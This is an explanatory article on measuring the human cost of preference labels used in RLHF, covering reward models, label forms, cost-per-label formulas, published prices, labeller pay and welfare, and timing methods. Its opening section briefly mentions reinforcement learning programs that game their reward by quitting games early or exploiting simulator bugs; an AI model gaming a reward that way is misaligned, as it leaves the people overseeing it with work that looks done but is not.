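# Measuring the true human cost of preference labels in alignment training

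## What preference labels are and how they train a model

A preference label is one recorded human judgment of how good an AI model's outputs are. Most often, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, collect thousands of these judgments. They train the model on them at a late stage, after it has learned to write from a very large body of text. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anyone who gives labels is a labeller, whether a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user. Preference labels are still in use, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material.

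### Why people judge instead of writing a formula

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The rules of chess provide the score, but nobody knows how to write a scoring formula for most of what people want from a chatbot.

The difficulty of specifying a reward predates chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a rough formula may lead to behaviour that scores well without scrambling the egg properly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists real cases of this, including programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points and programs that exploit bugs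 in a simulator.

Christiano and colleagues showed people two video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify but that most people recognise at once. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that with text, too, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

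Some tasks need no labeller, because a program can check the answer to a sum or run a piece of code. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that no such check exists for whether a story is engaging. Human labels therefore matter most where correctness is hard to verify, which also makes labellers' mistakes hard to spot.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The request is the prompt, and the model produces two answers. Answer A reads: "Blot the stain without rubbing. Rinse with cold water, dab on a little wool detergent and rinse again." Answer B reads: "Blot the stain, then rinse it with hot water and wool detergent. Dry the jumper flat, away from radiators." B's advice about drying is useful, but rinsing with hot water is a serious mistake because it can shrink wool. A labeller reads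 both answers and picks A.

That pick covers only two short texts, but the model will write millions of others, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what labellers would pick. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, or score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI took a language model, removed the final layer, which chooses the next word, and trained the rest to output a score.

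The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the reward model gives the answers scores rA and rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 4 would give 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Comparisons between answers to one prompt therefore cannot show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

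Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probability to the picks people made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that pick. Here it is 0.37 if the labeller picks A. If the labeller had skimmed past "hot" and picked B, the penalty would be 1.17, and training would push the scores more than twice as hard (0.69 against 0.31) in the wrong direction. A mistaken label can therefore make the reward model worse as well as waste the labeller's time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap between the scores.

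The reward model then scores answers in place of the labeller. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The score includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. For InstructGPT, labellers wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and then ranked outputs for 33,000. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

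Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It scores an answer by dividing the answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the starting model, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. These scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the model trains directly on the labelled pairs. Each step makes the picked answer more probable and the other less probable, with the strongest effect when the current scores put the pair in the wrong order. DPO saves computation and a good deal of engineering, but labellers still have to do the same work to produce each pair.

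In either method, the human work goes into the labels, and someone else may have done it long before. For example, the training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a reinforcement learning stage that needed no new labels. It used a publicly available reward model and took only the prompts, not the labels, from an older preference dataset. Any human judgment behind the reward model had already been collected by another project.

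### The forms a label can take

Labellers can judge two answers in other ways besides picking one. Here is how a labeller might record a judgment of the two wool answers in each of the common forms.

| Form | What the labeller gives | The wool answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict comparison | The better of two outputs, with "equal" not allowed | A is better |
| Tie | A statement that two outputs are equally good | A and B are equally good (from a labeller who thinks B's drying tip makes up for the hot water) |
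| Graded preference | The better output and by how much | A is slightly better |
| Rating | A score for one output on a fixed scale | A: 4 out of 5. B: 2 out of 5 |
| Ranking of several | An order for three or more outputs | With two further answers: C, A, D, B |
| Critique | An account of what is good or bad | "B's drying advice is useful, but hot water can shrink wool." |
| Marked passage | Highlighted words, often with a reason | In B, disliked: "hot water" (wrong). Liked: "Dry the jumper flat" (useful) |
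| Edit | A corrected version of the output | B with "cold" in place of "hot" |

A strict comparison records only which response the labeller preferred. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly, which is a large part of its appeal. But from this one pair, a reward model could as easily learn that labellers dislike radiators as that they dislike hot water. Kaufmann and colleagues note that comparisons carry little information per label, which makes reward models prone to credit the wrong feature. Telling which feature matters takes many more pairs, with the features mixed differently.

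A tie is direct evidence that the gap between two scores is close to zero. Strict comparisons can show this only when many forced choices on the same pair split about evenly. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a choice for each option, which pulls the two scores together, and they dropped pairs that people said they could not compare. Other researchers have extended the Bradley-Terry approach to cover ties, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does for DPO.

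Graded preferences also record how much better one response is than the other. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of more than 40,000 labelled pairs from NVIDIA, labellers rated each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Whether the extra detail helps depends on how training uses it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) multiplied the penalty for each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, and their reward model's score on a standard test rose from 91.5 to 92.7. When they instead used the strengths to set a minimum gap between the two responses' scores, the result stayed at 91.5. Some developers discard the strengths altogether. Lambert describes early work that collected preferences on an eight-point scale but trained only on which response was better.

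A rating shows how good each answer is, not just which is better. Scores of 4 and 2 mark A as decent and B as poor, whereas "A is better" could also describe two bad answers. A reward model can learn to predict ratings directly, without paired answers. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer collects a rating on a two-point scale. But ratings are coarse, so they can miss differences between answers. The HelpSteer2-Preference labellers both rated and compared the same pairs, and when two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

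Ranking lets a labeller read a prompt once and compare many answers to it. Ouyang and colleagues gave labellers between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. These pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the training pairs too closely to predict new ones well. The team had to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in training. A ranking of nine answers is one recorded judgment, and so one label, but a paper that counts pairs would list it as 36.

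The remaining forms of label describe what is wrong with an answer and how to fix it. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) observes that a low mark for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is, especially in an answer of thousands of words. Its labellers wrote critiques of two to ten sentences per answer. Written critiques do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, so they need a different training method. The team trained one model to write critiques and another to revise answers using them.

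Marking passages shows more exactly where a response is good or bad. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked labellers to highlight what they liked and disliked and to tick reasons. The language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each version formed a training pair with the one before it. In the wool case, such a pair might differ by a single word, so training is much less likely to credit the wrong feature. Detailed feedback can also train several reward models at once, each to detect one category of error, as in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023).

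A labeller who edits a response writes the better text directly. After "hot" is changed to "cold" in B, the edited version is arguably the best of the three answers, because it keeps the drying advice that A lacks. Choosing between A and B could not have produced it. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that a correction can also count as a comparison, with the corrected version preferred to the original.

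Projects often combine these forms. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which deals with AI agents that handle sensitive information, one annotation includes a choice between two responses, yes/no answers about what each response leaked or left out, written descriptions of the problems, and a rationale. It makes little sense to record such an annotation in the same category as a single click.

### Labels on the horizontal axis

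Papers that propose a better training method tend to plot the model's performance against a single measure of human input, the number of labels. The method whose performance rises fastest is considered the most label-efficient, where label efficiency means performance reached per label collected. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) remark in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that such plots are common, and their Google DeepMind study bases its claim of a more than tenfold saving in labels on one. The labels came from a simulated labeller, a model that stands in for people, so the experiment involved no human labelling time to measure.

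Other recent work also counts labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that a method given 500 labels matches ordinary training on 1,000 to 2,500. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) aims to minimise the number of queries to labellers, but notes that a single label in medicine may require expert knowledge and careful judgment.

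The number of labels is a fair measure of the work within a study if every label has the same form and concerns similar material. Across studies it can be a poor measure, even for labels of the same form. In Christiano and colleagues' study, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, labellers took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers based on a source document. Each choice counts as one label, although the second kind took roughly a hundred times as long.

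Counting labels instead of hours can also make a good design look worse than it is. Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips instead of the whole runs of behaviour used in earlier work. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. A chart with the number of labels on its horizontal axis would exaggerate the increase in human time by at least a factor of ten.

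## What to count as cost, from minutes to money

The time a person spends on one label is only part of its cost. Someone has to write guidelines, then train and test the labellers. Several people may judge the same pair, someone else may check their answers, and some of the work is discarded. Platforms that supply labellers also charge a fee. Two projects with the same hourly pay and the same labelling time can therefore pay very different amounts for the labels they train on.

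### From one minute to a cost per usable label

A usable label is one that survives quality checks and goes into training. Its average cost is

C = [w × t × n × (1 + r) × (1 + f)] / (1 − d) + S / U

- w is hourly pay.
- t is labelling time in hours, which covers reading the answers, deciding between them and entering the choice.
- n is the number of people who judge each item.
- r is review time as a share of labelling time.
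- f is the platform's or agency's fee as a share of pay.
- d is the share of items that the project pays for and then discards.
- S is the set-up cost: recruitment, training, qualification tests, guidelines and software.
- U is the number of usable labels at the end.

The formula assumes that reviewers earn the same as labellers. The example below applies the formula's first part to a one-minute comparison, using invented figures.

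| Step | Calculation | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller takes 60 seconds at $20 an hour | $20 ÷ 60 | $0.33 |
| Three labellers judge each pair | × 3 | $1.00 |
| Review adds 10% to the time | × 1.10 | $1.10 |
| The platform adds 25% to the pay | × 1.25 | $1.38 |
| The project discards 20% of the pairs | ÷ 0.80 | $1.72 |

The label costs about five times the hourly wage multiplied by the measured labelling time. Most of the increase comes from using three labellers, assuming their majority answer enters training as one label. If the project trained on all three judgments separately, the cost per label would drop to $0.57, but the total cost would stay the same. A published price per label therefore means little unless the project also states what it counted as one label.

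The cost per usable label is the cost per collected label divided by the share of work kept, so it rises faster as more work is discarded. Discarding 20% of the work raises the cost by a quarter, discarding half doubles it, and discarding 80% multiplies it by five.

Set-up costs matter most in small projects. Suppose 30 labellers each spend two paid hours on training and a test, which costs $1,500 in total including the platform's fee, and a researcher spends 40 hours at $60 an hour on guidelines and a pilot. The set-up costs $3,900. That adds about $0.20 per label if the project collects 20,000 usable labels, but $3.90 per label if it collects 1,000, which is more than twice the per-label cost of the labelling itself.

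This also reduces the savings from methods that need fewer labels. In this example, cutting the number of labels tenfold, from 20,000 to 2,000, cuts the total cost only fivefold, from about $38,300 to $7,300.

Without pay and fees, the same formula gives human time. The one-minute comparison takes just over four minutes of labelling and review per usable label. A set of 1,000 usable labels would need about 69 hours, plus 100 hours of set-up. Counting only one minute per label would give 17 hours. Hours are also easier to compare across countries and years than dollars are.

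### What published prices include

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that each of their human-labelled preference pairs cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, and each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. If the quickest pair cost $0.10 and the slowest $0.70, the rate would be $36 an hour for the first and $8.40 for the second. The prices are therefore more likely to be piece rates or averages over many pairs than the cost of single pairs at one hourly wage.

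Several of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay to speed up the project. Labellers could consult search engines and AI models, and they dropped pairs they could not decide on. The estimate is not broken down, so it is unclear whether it covers those tools or the time spent on dropped pairs.

Liu and colleagues also suggest budgeting by multiplying the number of pairs at each stage by a price per pair. They assume $0.50 for a pair labelled by a person, $0.05 for one labelled by an AI model guided by human examples, and $0.01 for one that passes through automatic filtering. For a $50,000 budget, they suggest 50,000 human-labelled pairs, 500,000 AI-labelled pairs and several million filtered ones. The human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs would use up the whole budget, and three million filtered pairs would cost another $30,000. The total is also very sensitive to the price of human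 labels. At $1.72 per pair instead of $0.50, the human-labelled pairs alone would cost $86,000.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) itemises its costs in more detail, though for a different kind of labelling. Six workers read 5,000 short German TikTok comments and marked hostility towards immigrants, at a total cost of $416, or $0.083 a comment. This covered £18 for a qualification test, £54 for a pilot, £162 for the main round and a £77.92 platform fee, which added a third to the workers' pay. The total excludes the cost of designing the task.

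The $0.083 per label is an average over the whole study and would not hold for a smaller one. The study prices a set of 530 labels at $44 using that rate, but anyone who wanted only those labels would still need to test the workers and run a pilot, which together cost about $128 including the fee.

Review can also take much more than the 10% in the invented example. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems find relevant documents and images, people took 10 minutes on average to label a question, and validators took another 4 minutes to check it, so review added 40% to the labeling time.

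The cost of discarded work depends on when the project discards it. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a collection of preference data with written criteria for each choice, removed 38% of its samples: 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and 15% because labellers could not agree on the better output. If the criteria were filtered before anyone compared outputs, labellers judged 77 of every 100 samples and 62 were kept. About 19% of the comparison work was then wasted, half the overall discard rate. A budget should therefore give each stage its own discard rate.

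Discarding answers can more than double the cost of labels, as Hartmann (2026) shows in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*. Participants read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, one specific person or an unspecified person. The 41 crowdworkers who had declared English language as a skill cost $40.98 per 100 comments. Hartmann used answers from only 18 of them but had to pay all 41, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable answers. Seven local students cost $68.75 per 100, and Hartmann concludes that they were cheaper per usable answer.

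That conclusion depends on filtering one group and not the other. Hartmann first excluded people who scored below chance on comments that needed outside context, then kept the more accurate half of those who remained. This rule discards at least half the participants however good they are. It kept only two of the seven students, yet the $68.75 figure is calculated as if all seven students' answers were usable. Under the same rule, the students would have cost about $241 per 100.

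The rule is also a doubtful test of who was useful. The students averaged 80.8% accuracy, while the people who passed the filter averaged 78.5%. Hartmann also gives a cost per 100 correct answers, which is lower for the crowdworkers, at $59.82 against $85.13. But this figure is based on the $40.98 price and includes correct answers from people whose work Hartmann had discarded. Anyone comparing two sources of labels should decide in advance how to discard work and apply the same rule to both.

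### Human prices against AI prices

AI labels, which are judgments made by a model instead of a person, look much cheaper than any of these. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used 2023 prices to estimate that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. They based the human figure on Google Cloud's prices for classification work, which were $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. A Reddit post and two summaries of it averaged 304 words in total, and 304 ÷ 50 × $0.11 is $0.67.

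The estimate for the AI label was based on the price of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each judgment needed 830 tokens (word fragments) of input and 61 of output. It was run twice, with the summaries in opposite order, because models can favour an answer based on its position.

A price per word doesn't reflect how hard the choice is. Comparing two nearly identical summaries costs the same as comparing a good one with a terrible one of equal length. At $20 an hour, the $0.67 estimate pays for two minutes of one person's time, which is plausible for this task, but the estimate isn't based on measured times. Lee and colleagues note that it also leaves out labeller training, the difference between experts and crowdworkers, and the work of setting up the AI labelling.

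Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, report a much larger gap, with human labels costing hundreds of times more than AI labels. At Tencent, a Chinese technology company, having three people label one pair cost 6.3 yuan in total. An AI model labelled a prompt with nine answers for 0.32 yuan. The team put the cost of human labels for such a prompt at about 150 yuan, although its 36 pairs at 6.3 yuan each would come to 227 yuan.

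However, a buyer doesn't need 36 separate human comparisons, because a labeller can rank the nine answers instead, as InstructGPT's labellers did. The cheap AI labels were also poor. Human evaluators checked a sample and found that the AI had picked the better answer in only 58.6% of the pairs where it named a winner, compared with about 50% for coin flips. A more elaborate procedure raised this to 68.35% for 0.35 yuan per prompt.

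Newer models do better on some tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, labels from GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001 each, and classifiers trained on 3,800 of them roughly matched or beat those trained on the same number of human labels. But this comparison required a test set of 1,200 comments labelled by people, which took 4,350 of the study's 8,150 human judgments because three or six people read each comment. A project that buys AI labels still needs some human labels to check them, and its set-up budget should include the cost of those human labels.

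### How a price gets borrowed

Researchers who reuse an old dataset often have no record of what it cost, so they use a price from another source. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human or Synthetic?* to find out what a fixed budget buys. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human preference data or AI-made data, spending the same amount on each kind of data. They then measured the win rate, the share of cases in which an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

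Banerjee and colleagues priced every human sample at $1.30. They based this on the project described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). They divided the project's labour bill, which they give as at least $60,000, by the 39,000 conversations in the paper or the roughly 45,000 in the public dataset. This gave a range of about $1.30 to $1.55, and they used the lower end.

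But the workers in that project did much more than compare two answers. They tried to get a chatbot to say something harmful, typically over one to four turns. At each turn they wrote a message and chose between two replies, and at the end they rated how well the attack had worked. Most were crowdworkers who earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or at least $1.50 per conversation. The borrowed figure of $1.30 is therefore too low for one of these conversations, though it is still too high for a quick comparison.

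Banerjee and colleagues then applied the $1.30 price to very different material. Their samples from HelpSteer3 averaged 1,052 tokens, about three times as many as those from a set of Reddit summaries. A third dataset took its preferences from votes on Reddit, so there were no labellers to pay. They acknowledge that the price is an estimate of what similar data would cost to commission, not what each dataset actually cost.

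The AI-made data cost $0.0102 a sample for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. These prices include conversations that the team generated and then filtered out, as well as 32 AI judgments for every pair. The human price covers only labour and leaves out the cost of samples that the team removed while cleaning the datasets. The 32 judgments were cheap because the judging model cost about a hundredth as much per token as GPT-4 had in Lee and colleagues' estimate.

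On helpfulness, $200 to $400 of AI-made data was enough for high win rates. Human data needed 10,000 samples to compete, which cost $13,000 at the assumed price, and even then it beat the best AI-made result for only two of the three models. Banerjee and colleagues tested other human prices only between $1.00 and $1.60 per sample, so the comparison below covers a wider range.

| Price per human sample | Origin of the price | 10,000 samples | Multiple of $400 |
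|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | Lowest estimate from Liu and colleagues | $1,000 | 2.5 |
| $0.33 | One minute at $20 an hour (invented) | $3,300 | 8 |
| $0.67 | Lee and colleagues | $6,700 | 17 |
| $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues | $13,000 | 33 |
| $1.72 | Full cost of the same minute (invented) | $17,200 | 43 |

AI-made data is cheaper at every price in the table, by a factor of 2.5 to 43. That advantage could disappear at the low end, because Banerjee and colleagues tested no human dataset for helpfulness between 769 and 10,000 samples, and human data may catch up well before 10,000. At $0.10 a sample, $400 buys 4,000 human samples, and the experiment does not show how well a model trained on those would perform.

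The summarisation result would hold even if human labels were free. With 10,000 human samples, all three models stayed below the best result from AI-made data, and one was still below it with 12,000.

The human and AI-made datasets contained different prompts and answers, so the experiment compares whole datasets, and neither result shows that an AI labels as well as a person. A test of the labels alone would need people and a model to judge the same pairs.

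### What labellers earn

Hourly rates vary widely in recent studies. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, paid the equivalent of $15 an hour in September 2025 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The TikTok study paid £9 an hour (about $12), a good rate according to Prolific, another platform for online workers. Hartmann paid Prolific workers £15 an hour and describes this as very high for the platform.

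Expertise does not always raise labellers' pay. The people who labelled questions for MRMR worked in their own academic subjects for a base rate of $7 an hour, which was competitive with teaching assistants' wages at their universities. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an early project on training models to be both helpful and harmless, estimated that its labellers earned $7.02 to $9.09 an hour through a data company, nearly twice the local average or more. In these examples, pay follows the local labour market more than the difficulty of the work.

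Anyone who pays for expertise also needs a way to check it. Hartmann's crowdworkers with a declared skill in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those without one.

Researchers chose to publish these rates, and those who pay badly have less reason to publish theirs, so typical pay may be lower. Doctors and lawyers may cost far more, because a project competes with their normal work. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, the one-minute comparison that cost $1.72 would cost $12.89.

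### Costs that no invoice shows

Some labelling time is missing from the bill because nobody pays for it. The TikTok study recruited eight people and kept six after the qualification test. The £18 listed for the test equals six people's pay for 20 minutes at £9 an hour, so the total seems to leave out the other two people's time, whether or not they were paid.

Waiting has the same effect. Suppose a labeller earns $20 for each hour of labelling but spends another 15 minutes looking for tasks or waiting for the next batch. The real wage is $16 an hour, and a project that counts only paid time misses a fifth of the labeller's time. (These figures are invented too.)

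Payment by the piece also shifts the cost of slow items from the project to the labeller. A long answer takes more time to read but earns no more money, so labellers have a reason to hurry. Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowdworkers reused one template for many attacks, changing only a word or two. These conversations still counted towards the total, although some were of little use.

Labelling harmful material also puts strain on people. Ganguli and colleagues paid reviewers at least $20 an hour to read and rate the attacks. They paid by time worked rather than by quota because safety professionals had warned that quotas increase stress. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and the instructions encouraged breaks. Research staff kept in touch with them daily in a shared chat channel. Safe RLHF's labellers had regular in-person meetings for support. Such measures take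 staff time and slow labelling, so a budget that leaves them out either understates the cost or leaves the labellers to bear the strain.

It is hard to know how much strain remains. Ganguli and colleagues collected 49 survey responses from a pool of 15 reviewers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". These results are reassuring, but the survey was optional and reviewers answered it sporadically, so those who found the work distressing may have answered less often or left.

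Users give preference labels without pay. For example, ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to a question and asks them to pick one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. The company also cannot use the usual checks, such as slipping in questions with known answers or asking users to repeat a judgment.

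Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless users pick each model about half the time. If an attentive user picks the stronger model with probability μ, then a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

P = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

When μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user with attentiveness 0.2 picks it 54% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from past choices, and the company trains only on labels from users above a threshold.

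We can't tell how attentive a user is from their picks alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or barely attentive if μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest first estimating μ from a few dozen pairs that engineers or language experts label.

The method also needs a history for each user. Over 25 choices, a user who clicks at random will pick the stronger model 50% of the time on average, give or take 10 percentage points, so even a true rate of 70% is barely distinguishable from chance. More seriously, the simplest version assumes the same μ for everyone, so it can't distinguish a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style from a careless one, and the filter removes the careful user's labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which would help only if the groups capture those differences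 in taste.

The company pays almost no wages for these labels, but it may discard a large share of them, and the filtering takes work to set up. The labels also take users' time. If a million people each spend ten seconds on a choice, the total is about 2,800 hours. Under Cai and Li's scheme, users spend part of that time reading answers from a model the company already knows is worse.

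## How to measure labelling time and mental effort

Labelling time is the t in the cost formula, so any error in measuring it makes the cost estimate wrong. If a project logs two minutes for a label that took one, its estimate for labelling and review will be twice what it should be. This error is easy to make because a computer records when a page opened and when someone clicked, but not whether anyone was working in between.

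### Starting and stopping the clock

The simplest rule is to start the clock when the prompt and answers appear and stop it when the labeller submits. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) timed doctors judging answers to patients' questions, from when one answer appeared until the doctor moved on to the next. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) leaves out page loading time, which depends on the connection, not the task. Labellers still have to wait for the page, though, so a project that pays by the hour should log loading time separately.

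Labelling time should include the time spent reading. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports times with and without reading for people who judged web pages. Strict comparisons were the fastest label when only deciding time was counted, but they took longer than ratings when reading was included, because each comparison required reading two pages. A project pays for the reading, so its budget should use the time that includes it. Deciding time alone is useful only if labellers have already read both texts for some other reason.

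Timing each stage separately shows how long raters spend reading and how long they spend rating. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) logs the first reading separately from the ratings of style and content. Low ratings took longer than high ones, but part of the extra time went into a second label, a short critique, because the interface asked for specific problems whenever someone gave a low rating.

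### Logging activity and breaks

A long time between start and stop can mean that the item was hard or that the labeller took a phone call. To tell which, the software also has to log clicks, scrolling, key presses and switches to other browser tabs.

Using an activity log to time labellers can leave out some of their work. *PAGAN* (2019), a tool for labelling emotion in videos, pauses when the labeller switches to another tab. That works for videos, but the labellers behind Skywork-Reward-V2 could use search engines, and this clock would have stopped while they looked things up. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), He, Qi and colleagues recorded the time of every interaction while people compared two answers. A project could use such a log to remove idle pauses of more than, say, 30 seconds, but someone reading a long answer carefully may not touch the mouse for 40 seconds. Asking "Were you taking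 a break?" after a few idle minutes would settle many of these cases.

Mouse tracking can show how much of a text someone read and, unlike eye tracking, needs no special equipment. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded which words the pointer passed over while people compared two responses. The researchers dropped the 1.9% of trials in which the pointer covered less than 10% of the words. They did not expect close to full coverage, and they note that a labeller can sometimes decide after reading very little, such as when one response is far too wordy. People can also read without moving the mouse, so low coverage is a reason to check a label again but does not prove the labeller was careless.

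### Comparing label forms fairly

A study that tests whether one form of label is faster than another should have the same people use both, on similar items and in random order. Otherwise, differences between people can outweigh any difference between the forms. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), all labellers compared the same 60 pairs of stories, but the median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest person to 418 for the slowest. For the same reason, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which uses response time as a sign of how strong a preference is, compares times only within groups such as one person's labels.

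When the same people test two labelling tools, the order in which they use them matters because people get faster with practice. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, asked ten employees of a technology company to label chatbot conversations for 25 minutes in a spreadsheet and 25 minutes in a new tool called CAL. Everyone completed more labels in the second session, whichever tool they used. Half the group started with each tool, so practice helped both equally, and the average number of labels differed by less than 2% between the tools. If everyone had started with the spreadsheet, CAL would have looked faster.

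A paid warm-up reduces this problem. Its time belongs in the set-up cost and not in the time per label.

The analysis should also allow for differences between people and items. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), AI suggestions cut the mean video-labelling time from 190 to 146 seconds. The statistical model gave each person and each video its own baseline and predicted the logarithm of the time, so the effect could be expressed as a percentage. The coefficient for assistance was −0.263, and exp(−0.263) is 0.769, so assisted labels took 23.1% less time, with a plausible range of 12.1% to 32.8%. Simply comparing the means gives the same 23.1% but doesn't show how uncertain that figure is.

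Researchers can also fix the labelling time and compare the results. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools, and the researchers compared the behaviour that programs learned from the feedback. The newer tool did better in seven of the ten sessions, though if the tools were equally good, it would do at least this well by chance about 17% of the time. This design avoids most of the difficulties of timing single labels, and it measures how good a model a given amount of human time produces, which is what a buyer cares about.

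### Mean, median and outliers

Suppose five labels took 40, 50, 60, 70 and 600 seconds. The mean is 164 seconds and the median, the middle value, is 60. Without the last label, the mean falls to 55.

The mean is the figure to use for estimating total time, because multiplying it by the number of labels gives the total. The median shows how long a typical item takes, which helps when setting a piece rate or spotting an unusual labeller. For 1,000 labels like these, the mean of 164 seconds implies 46 hours, while the median implies only 17. If the labeller spent the 600 seconds on a long and difficult answer, a budget based on the median would run out with most of the work undone. If the labeller was at lunch, the right estimate is about 15 hours. The activity log matters because no formula can be used to tell which of these happened.

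In real data, the gap between the mean and median times remains even after researchers remove extreme times. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) reports a mean of 136 seconds and a median of 76 for people writing factual claims based on Czech articles, excluding times of up to 10 seconds and of 600 seconds or more. A budget based on that median would cover only 56% of the total time.

Studies use several kinds of rule to remove times that look wrong. Some set fixed limits, such as the 10 and 600 seconds above. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which covers music comparisons, excludes records with more than 500 seconds of listening. CH-Wang and colleagues set their limits from the data, dropping any time more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median. The interquartile range is the difference between the time a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the time three-quarters of the way up. In the example,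 those two times are 50 and 70 seconds, so the range is 20 seconds and the rule keeps times from 30 to 90 seconds.

The same five labels come out differently under each rule.

| Rule | What happens to the 600 seconds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Stays | 164 |
| Drop times over 30 minutes | Stays | 164 |
| Keep only times from 20 to 420 seconds | Dropped | 55 |
| Drop times more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median | Dropped | 55 |
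| Remove idle pauses over 30 seconds | Falls to 65, if 535 seconds were one break | 57 |

Removing the pause is the best of these rules if the log is accurate, because it keeps the time the person spent working on the label. The other rules keep or drop the whole record. If a project drops one of five times but still trains on all five labels, it should estimate the total time by multiplying the mean of the remaining four times by five.

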